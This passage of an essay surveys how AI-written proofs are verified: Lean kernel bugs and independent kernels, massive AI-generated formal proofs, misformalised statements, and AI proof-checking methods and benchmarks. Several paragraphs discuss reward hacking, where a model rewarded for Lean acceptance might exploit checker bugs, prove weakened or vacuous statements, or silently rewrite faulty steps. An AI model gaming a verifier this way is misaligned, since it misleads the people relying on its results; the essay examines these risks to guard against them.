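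Some evidence against Paulson's claim appeared two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity model to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. Paulson's claim may still be literally true, since these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from false theorems in circulation. But they suggest that two separately written kernels usually have different bugs.

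### More kernels

These bugs matter more now that AI systems write most of the large proofs. De Moura quotes Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding back doors in proof assistants. A model that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. However, Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

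AI is also good at finding the bugs for people who want to fix them. Lean now has better defences than it had in July. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced a command that exports a proof and checks it with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in under two minutes.

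Although Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, a false theorem would get past both only if the official kernel made errors in checking both that proof and the theorem, and con-leche had a matching bug. Con-leche could also fail because of a fault in its compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. To let a false theorem through, a compiler fault would now have to occur in both languages.

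I find this fairly reassuring, because the remaining risk seems much smaller than the risk that a referee has missed an error in a hundred-page paper.

### Proofs with millions of lines

Until recently, the main drawback of formal proof was the labour it required. The table compares Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which people wrote using older proof assistants, with three formal proofs that AI systems wrote in Lean in 2026.

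| Theorem | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million | months, including finding the proof |

Mathlib, which people built over nine years, has 2.5 million lines.

Anthropic announced the Fermat proof in September. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, already had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise much of the same theorem. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he tried to compile Anthropic's code in a sandbox on his own computer and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code still took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, but the proof passed comparator.

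In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result. He was already 99.9% sure of the proof, and most number theorists were completely sure. He is more interested in what the speed makes possible, since the work took Anthropic 11 days. Some papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts", and a formal proof would show exactly what those results are.

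The classification of finite simple groups was a better test of the published record. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the ones that all finite groups break down into. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October, the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the full classification (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

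The formalization could not follow the published proof everywhere. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, John Walter published the argument in 1986, and it depends on a claim that is false for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, to find another route, using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976. Huxiu counts 34 major logical discrepancies in the published proofs.

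Cook (2026) summarizes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. The error was in print for forty years in one of the most famous proofs in mathematics, and only a few people could have been expected to notice it. A formal proof had to cover every case, including PSL₂(49), but repairing the argument still took help from specialists.

The Riemann hypothesis says where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are spread out. It had no published proof to follow. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Levent Alpöge released only Lean code on 20 November because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

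Lean's users checked it in about a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they went through four questions that Buzzard had proposed eight days earlier for judging AI-written Lean code:

1. **Does the formal statement say what it should?** Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
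2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Comparator and a similar tool both confirmed that it does.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron (the Rust translation) and several other checkers all accepted the exported proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks that Rubinstein ran on computers at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems use only the three standard axioms, replayed everything through the kernel, and ran nanoda on the nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on. He found no errors.

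Checking may soon take much less computation. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours. But de Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, and says the present way of running independent kernels won't cope with projects that large.

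The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, although hardly anyone can yet explain why it is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long, and thirteen hypotheses in it still had to be proved on paper. People could confirm the result without understanding those hypotheses, but they did have to understand the formal statement, and for this theorem they had done that work before the proof appeared.

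## Who checks that the formal statement says the right thing?

Lean can check a proof, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. If it doesn't, it is a misformalisation. Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example on his blog Xena. With different names for the variables, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
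```

A formal statement can compile in Lean and look like Fermat's Last Theorem but still be false. One example is the statement that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless. A false statement has no proof, so anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck and probably find out why. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe such a mistake in a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI systems. A hypothesis was meant to pick out the shortest period of a repeating sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But every sequence repeats after 0 steps,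 so no sequence meets the hypothesis. A theorem about all the sequences that meet it is then vacuously true, and an AI system can prove it without doing any combinatorics.

Lean's arithmetic conventions can also cause mistakes. Lean defines 2 divided by 0 as 0, and for natural numbers it also defines 2 − 3 as 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something else.

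### Statements that need thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean could find the mistake in Buzzard's example in seconds, because the statement uses only arithmetic. But many theorems are about objects that Mathlib does not yet define. Whoever formalises such a theorem has to write the definitions too, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

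The classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem. The file that contains Axiom Math's formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-written library. Buzzard says about 5,600 of these lines are crucial because they define the groups in the classification, including the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no regular family. He has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

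Specialists still have to check the crucial definitions, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof. The formal proof has about 7,700 lines for every line of these definitions. Specialists need to know what each group is supposed to be, but they don't have to follow the argument. This check is necessary because Lean would not have caught the wrong definition that Momus invented in First Proof. Momus could have written it in Lean and proved a theorem about it.

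Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence for the classification statement is that Axiom's code proves it. But a proof is better evidence against some mistakes than others. Take the theorem that every prime below 20 is on the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19. If a typing error turns 17 into 15, the theorem becomes false and nobody can prove it. If the error adds 15 and leaves 17 there, the theorem is still true, and Lean will accept a proof. Similarly, a proof that every finite simple group is on a list shows that the list leaves none out, but not that everything on the list belongs there.

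### How often experts get statements wrong

The best evidence comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), by a team that Buzzard leads at Imperial College London. The team spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 Annals papers, and reviewed each statement in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and checked the models' findings themselves.

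| What the AI audits found | Statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| A mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
| An assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

People who knew both Lean and the mathematics got 22% of the statements wrong, even after a careful review. Most of the statements were also easy to state in Lean. The team had rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 they formalised, 36 were rated 1 and none was rated 4 or 5. They fixed all the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since.

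The seven missing assumptions were mostly trivial, but each omission made the published theorem false as written. One paper gives an upper limit for a positive number that includes the factor log ℓ. When ℓ is 1, this factor is 0, so the theorem would make a positive number no greater than 0. The theorem needed the assumption that ℓ is at least 2. Other papers leave a convention unstated, such as whether a "solution" of an equation is an ordinary smooth function or something rougher that solves the equation only in an averaged sense. The team sometimes had to ask the authors.

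Formal Conjectures, a public collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, has a longer record of corrections. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 formalised statements and 511 merged fixes as of 2 October 2026, or about one fix for every seven statements. That ratio is not an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and others may still be wrong. The maintainers count differently, and in *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report 291 fixed misformalisations among 7,559 statements, a total that includes 2,752 small tests and supporting lemmas.

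They also checked a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them research results, and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than they should have been, which could let someone get credit for proving too little.

Non-specialists can find many of these errors. In 252 of the 291 fixed cases, the original statement was accurate and explicit, but the person formalising it translated it badly. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + x. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient for every higher power of x, and for 1 + x these are all 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition. A Lean expert could notice this without knowing anything about the problem.

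Another 23 cases came from conventions that the source didn't state, and spotting those errors usually takes someone who knows the field. Errors that only specialists can see may be more common than this, since the count covers only errors that somebody noticed.

### Lean code for a different theorem

A formal statement can also be accurate without being the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem.

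One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that it was, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published the release while some of the formalisations were unfinished. But a reader who assumes that Lean has checked the main theorem of every paper that comes with Lean code would be wrong about one in eight of these results.

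GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its usual smooth structure. In December OpenAI posted six papers that disprove it, with a Lean proof that one exception exists. One exception is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that stronger result, so readers who want to use it have to rely on the papers.

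### When Lean checks a different proof

Even if the formal statement matches the theorem exactly, the informal proof in the paper could still be wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with school algebra. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because when x is 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a valid formal proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

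Their main example, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, is much larger. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a solution can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. OpenAI also published a 166-page written proof.

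Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the written proof with the closest ones in the Lean code. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the differences in about three minutes each, but checking them by hand was slow and delicate.

One estimate in the written proof controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the Lean version uses m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid. In the written proof, the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the distance from the centre, which is fast enough for the total to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. Lean has therefore checked only the weaker estimate, though the written one may well be right.

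The other estimate is part of an argument that two solutions must be the same. The Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different route, without using a theorem that the written proof cites, so it would not reveal whether the written proof misapplied that theorem.

Neither difference casts doubt on OpenAI's theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. There is also reason to trust the formal statement, since Firsching and colleagues report that OpenAI took it from Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation. The Lean proof does not use the stronger estimate, so anyone who needs only the theorem can ignore the extra derivative. But Lean has not checked that estimate, which matters to anyone who wants to use it for another problem.

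Mismatches like these are likely when an AI system keeps revising a formal proof until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong, the system can replace it, and nobody learns that the paper contains an error. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a way to prevent this and demonstrates it in Euclidean geometry. The method splits the written proof into segments and makes the formal proof follow them, so that a gap in the argument shows up where it occurs.

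### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra works for any number r. But x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so neither n nor r exists.

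A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. But Lean accepts a translation that uses Mathlib's function for the smallest number in a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Then n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 4.

Here it is easy to see that n doesn't exist, but with a more complicated equation there may be no way to tell. Mathematicians working on one of David Hilbert's problems proved that any computer program can be turned into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Whether n exists then depends on whether some input makes a certain program run forever. No algorithm can answer that question for every program. Even a magic box that reveals whether a program stops on a given input would not be enough, roughly because there are infinitely many inputs to ask about. Bastounis and colleagues prove that equations with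 nine unknowns are enough for this, and they also construct even harder versions.

The mathematics seems right, but I doubt that it matters much for ordinary papers. It rules out a translator that always gives a correct answer, either a faithful translation or a refusal. A useful translator can also leave the question open. In Lean, it could write a theorem that requires a proof that n exists, just as the cancellation rule requires a proof that c is positive. This arguably changes the statement slightly, but the change is visible, and anyone who uses the theorem has to supply the proof. Human referees, who can't decide every such question either, ask the author to prove that the object exists.

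A translator can ask the author too. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops whenever a statement has more than one reading and lets the author choose. The author can also decline any repair it proposes. This should work well for people who formalise their own papers, but it will work less well if an AI system wrote the paper and the person who submitted it doesn't know which reading is right.

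Bastounis and colleagues' practical evidence worries me more than their theorem. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. A member of the Lean community looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, mostly by asking other AI systems, but the checks did not catch these errors. Uncomputable questions seem unlikely to have caused these failures.

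### Ways to test a formal statement

A good way to test a definition is to prove a well-known fact about it. Anyone who had tried to prove that 1 + x has only odd coefficients would have found the faulty definition at once. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements, many of this kind. Such tests would also work well for the classification of finite simple groups. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements and is the only simple group of that size. A Lean proof that the group in Axiom's library is simple and has 7,920 elements would therefore show that it is the right group, and an outsider could look up the number.

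Another way to check a formal statement is to have AI systems try to prove and disprove it. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly do this with the statements in their collection, and they say the results mainly reveal misformalisations. If an open problem turns out to have a three-line proof, the formal statement is probably wrong. It can still take some discussion to work out what a proof has settled. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that an AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by exploiting a version weaker than he intended. Firsching and colleagues write that the formal statement mistakenly included an extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not use it.

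Two people can also formalise a theorem independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. Lean's kernel checks that proof, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the two versions mean the same thing. The comparison exposes a mistake that only one of them made, but not one they share, such as misreading the paper in the same way or forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0.

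Back-translation turns the Lean code back into ordinary language, so a specialist who has never used Lean can compare it with the original. But Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem could come back as "for all natural numbers x, y and z", which sounds right to a reader who takes the natural numbers to start at 1, though in Lean they start at 0. Bastounis and colleagues add that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses back-translation as a baseline for a different method, which is based on the idea that a statement's meaning lies in what one can infer from it.

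AI audits help, since they found mistakes in 11 of the *Annals* statements after experts had reviewed them, but they can also create a lot of work. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, it found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may well raise fewer false alarms. The researchers suggest first running simple programs to look for known traps, such as division by a number that could be 0. Their programs raised 4,833 flags in about 10,000 problems, and in 398 cases certified that something was wrong. Many of the problems appear in several versions, so these numbers do not give an error rate.

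It also makes sense to tell an AI system what to do when it can't prove the intended statement. The instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid it to weaken a conclusion or add a hypothesis just to complete a proof. Instead, the system should keep the intended statement, mark the missing proof with `sorry` and report the problem. This makes failures easier to see, although someone still has to check that the system followed the instructions.

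The safest approach is to agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it, even by accident, to fit what they managed to prove. Formal Conjectures already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and of Hopf's question about the six-dimensional sphere when Alpöge announced his results, so what had to be formally proved was already fixed. This works for famous problems, which people have reason to formalise in advance. If an AI system proves a theorem nobody had thought to ask about, using definitions it wrote itself, a specialist has to read those definitions afterwards.

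## Can AI checkers find errors that people miss?

An AI checker can read a long proof in minutes and reread it as often as anyone will pay for. Its training data usually include papers from the proof's narrow field, so it is not quite the outsider that a mathematician from another field would be. Whether it finds errors that only specialists would see depends at least as much on what people ask it to do as on which model they use.

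Recall and precision measure how well a checker does. Recall is the share of real errors it finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. If a paper has four errors and the checker reports six, three of them real, the checker's recall is 75% and its precision is 50%.

### One verdict on the whole proof

The simplest AI checker, known as LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that reads a proof and labels it correct or incorrect. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the solutions. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of wrong proofs it rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%. The models scored between 77% and 88%.

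The wording of the prompt greatly affected scores. GPT-5.2's score fell by about 27 points with a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading, because that prompt made models reject too many correct proofs.

When a small model accepted a wrong proof, it often either repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself without mentioning that the proof lacked one. Naik and colleagues used this second tendency in one of their prompts by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

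The researchers used another AI system to search for more such prompts. A set of twelve caught all but a handful of 140 known errors when an objection under any one prompt counted as a catch. The strictest single prompt caught only 108. For actual grading, they made twelve calls to the model and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. This brought Qwen3.5-35B, a small model that anyone can download, roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

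For competition problems, a cheap model with good prompts does nearly as well as an expensive one. But an olympiad solution is short and relies on standard facts. A research proof can run to a hundred pages, and a model that checks it in one go has to keep track of every definition, hypothesis and lemma. Models tend to do worse at a task as their input grows, which researchers call context rot, so they can easily miss a condition like the one on the first page of Smith's imaginary paper.

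### Splitting the proof into modules

Lean avoids this problem because every lemma carries its own hypotheses. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, do something similar in ordinary prose. Their method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The prompt forbids the model to repair anything, and a further check compares the modules with the original.
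2. A model checks each module separately. It sees the premises and conclusions of any other modules that this one uses, and it assumes that those are correct.
3. A model reads all the objections, sets aside the trivial ones, and gives a verdict at whatever level of strictness the user chose. This step is called calibration.
4. The whole process runs k times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

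One of their examples is a wrong solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves that a set S never contains both a number d and its negative −d, but later uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first claim but not the second.

A reader who vaguely remembers that an earlier result "ruled out opposite signs" could easily miss this. The rewritten version puts the exact earlier statement next to the claim that relies on it, and the checker rejected the step. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake in First Proof when it slightly overstated a result from a published paper. A module contains only the author's account of such a paper, so somebody still has to read the paper itself. When Barkallah and colleagues tested their method on First Proof solutions, they told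 the checker to look up cited definitions on the web and confirm that the proof used each cited result correctly.

The rewriting seems to help more than the splitting. In one experiment on competition problems, the researchers skipped the rewriting and had a model judge each step of the original solution, with the whole solution in view. This approach needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the plain judge found in one. Calibration also matters, because without it the method did worse than the plain judge.

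### What repetition buys

Pessimistic aggregation means accepting a proof only if every run of the checker accepts it. More runs can only add objections, so recall goes up and precision usually goes down.

Suppose there are 50 wrong proofs and 50 correct ones, and each run has a 60% chance of rejecting a wrong proof and a 10% chance of rejecting a correct one. One run would reject about 30 wrong proofs and 5 correct ones, so about 86% of its rejections would be right. If one rejection in eight independent runs were enough to reject a proof, the runs would reject nearly all the wrong proofs, but also about 28 correct ones. Only about 64% of the rejections would be right.

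Real runs are far from independent. Barkallah and colleagues used the referee reports on First Proof's second batch to build FirstProofGradingBench, a small benchmark of 16 proofs with 24 errors in total. A single run of their method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors at 77% precision, while the plain judge found 54% at 76% precision. Repeated runs missed mostly the same errors, so repetition raised the method's figure only to 71%, whereas two independent runs at 66% each would have found 88%. Repetition hardly helped the plain judge.

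The other two benchmarks are larger. Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to 80 olympiad and Putnam problems, with every step labeled. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, and the modular one wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. ArxivMathGradingBench has 100 arXiv papers whose authors later announced a correction, with 109 known errors in total. The modular method did better than the plain judge on these papers, but still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

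Precision is hard to compare across these tests because they define a false alarm differently. On the arXiv papers, a report counted as false unless it matched an error the author had disclosed. Some of these "false" reports may be real errors that nobody has noticed, so the true precision is probably higher than the measured one. But a checker also got credit for naming the right lemma even if its reason was wrong, which could inflate its recall. FirstProofGradingBench required the checker to give the right reason as well.

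FirstProofGradingBench is the closest of the three to the problem of errors that only specialists can see, but it has just 16 proofs, and the gap between 54% and 66% amounts to about three errors. Only three of the proofs are correct, so the results give little evidence of how often the checker would reject good work. Barkallah and colleagues also left out every solution on which the referees disagreed, and those are presumably the hardest to judge. They were testing their own method, though one of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, also helps run First Proof and knows the referee reports well.

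### Proposing errors, then testing them

A mathematician who is told "the third line on page 12 divides by zero" can often check this in a minute, even if finding that line would have taken a week. OSVerify, a checker from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), relies on this difference by separating the search for possible errors from the decision about whether they are real.

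The first part, the proposer, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It focuses on one piece at a time but always has the full text available. It is meant to flag anything that might be wrong, so it raises many false alarms. The second part, the validator, gets the problem, the proof and one suspected error, which it classifies as a false alarm, a minor error or a substantial one.

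The validator judges each suspected error several times, and the error's score is the share of verdicts that call it "substantial". OSVerify rejects the proof if the highest score reaches a chosen cutoff. An objection therefore has to survive repeated examination before it leads to a rejection, whereas under pessimistic aggregation one bad run can cause a correct proof to be rejected.

Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for situations where AI systems produce many proofs, few are correct, and experts have little time. Because rejecting a correct proof could mean losing a discovery, they limit how many correct proofs the checker may reject and measure how many wrong ones it can remove within that limit. The table shows the share of wrong proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. Every method used gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it is weak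 on these problems.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means that the method could stay within the limit only by passing everything.

Suppose one in 20 AI-written proofs is correct. An expert who reads them all reads 20 proofs for every correct one. At the rates for First Proof problems, screening the proofs first by voting would cut this to about 14, and screening them with OSVerify would cut it to about 9. Either would save the expert useful time, but most of the proofs they read would still be wrong.

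These results somewhat overstate how well every method works, because the researchers set each cutoff knowing which proofs were correct. Someone using OSVerify on new proofs has to choose the cutoff in advance and may reject more correct proofs than intended. The First Proof set has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allowed a method to reject just one of them.

The validator can also screen the errors that other checkers report. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that when the validator judged the errors pseudo-formalization had proposed on Hard2Verify, the share of wrong proofs caught without rejecting any correct ones rose from 0 to 92.6%. Pseudo-formalization had been finding the errors, but its false alarms made it useless to anyone who needed to keep every correct proof.

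### Errors that twelve reviews missed

The checker OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found the confirmed mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints. Each preprint claimed progress on a central problem, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, and OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes.

Liu describes a case from number theory, where he and two co-authors had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. They put an early draft through twelve independent rounds of AI review, using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-6 Astra, and none found an error. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected.

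In a third case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture of Kamnitzer's for a manuscript by Q. Tang, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that again invalidated the proof.

All three accounts come from OSVerify's developers, who chose which cases to describe. In the Manin case, Liu was testing his own checker on his own theorem. The developers don't say how many of OSVerify's objections to these papers were wrong, or how many other papers it passed. OSVerify also calls a model many times for each proof, so twelve ordinary reviews may have used much less computation.

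Still, the errors are real, however the cases were selected. The cases show that OSVerify can find mistakes that good models miss when simply asked to review a paper, but they don't show how often. They also show that a paper can contain errors even when AI reviews find none. An editor who heard that twelve AI reviews had found nothing wrong with the Manin draft would probably have felt quite safe.

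### Checking by writing out every step

Mathematicians often test a doubtful step by trying to write it out in full. Yifeng Sun, an independent researcher, built a checker that does this to every step (*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, 2026). A model expands each step into a longer argument and lists everything the argument uses, with separate lists for facts from elsewhere in the proof, facts from outside literature, and trivial background. For each outside fact, the model must write down the exact statement and give either a proof or a precise source.

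Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" only when the expansion is complete, and "flawed" only when the model can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a theorem whose hypotheses fail. The model must recheck the supposed flaw before it rejects the proof. If it makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, it rejects the proof anyway.

Sun tested this on 21 AI-written solutions to problems from First Proof's first batch. Experts had judged 11 of them correct and 10 wrong. The checker rejected all 10 wrong proofs in each of three trials, while GPT-5.4, reading each proof as a whole, caught between seven and eight on average. The wrong proofs that GPT-5.4 missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in rigorous-looking arguments, which is close to the kind of error only specialists can see.

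The strict checker also rejected three correct proofs. One concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, which is a continuous group of symmetries. Specialists assume that such groups can be written as groups of matrices, but the general definition doesn't require this, so the checker rejected the proof for relying on it. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Experts expect those entries to be positive, but the problem's stated condition allowed them to be zero.

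A specialist would call these false alarms, but the assumptions were missing from the page, as they were from several of the *Annals* theorems that Buzzard's team put into Lean. An outsider who receives such an objection learns exactly which convention to ask a specialist about, and answering that question takes much less work than checking the proof.

Overall, the strict checker classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. A simpler version, which read the proof one sentence at a time without the lists, also classified 18 correctly but made different mistakes. It accepted one wrong proof and rejected two correct ones. Sun's method caught only one more wrong proof than the simpler version, which is weak evidence for it in a sample this small.

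Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". He suspects the model had learned from First Proof material on the internet, including the experts' comments. If so, its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on a new proof. Any test that uses public problems raises the same concern. Sun threw out runs of his own checker whose logs contained references to First Proof, but he could not inspect what the underlying model had learned in training.

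### Errors that authors later corrected

The largest of these tests is MathErrataBench, which appears in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It uses 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, which studies how to compute approximate answers reliably. The researchers compared each preprint with its later versions and identified 717 issues, most of them from the authors' own corrections, excluding typos and routine omitted algebra. They then tested eleven models on the original versions.

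| Model | All issues found | Serious issues found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 (best open model) | 52% | 89% |
| K2-Horizon's largest model | 36% | 55% |

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, meaning those with no known repair or whose repair would take an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result. This is probably the most encouraging figure so far for anyone hoping that AI can catch errors that authors and their colleagues overlook. The researchers' own model came eighth, so they had no obvious reason to make the test easy for GPT-6 Astra.

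The test did not penalise false alarms, though. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. On average, fewer than three of its reports per paper matched known issues, leaving roughly a dozen that did not. Some of these may be real problems that the authors never fixed. Nobody has counted how many are real, so the model's precision is unknown, and an author using it would have to check every report.

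The average model found 53% of the broken proof steps but only 44% of the cases in which a proof relied on a missing or false premise. In one such case, a paper applied an operator to an input for which the operator may not be defined. Misusing Smith's lemma on a twelve-hour clock is the same type of mistake, as are many errors that only specialists can see. The models found only 35% of the cases in which the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported.

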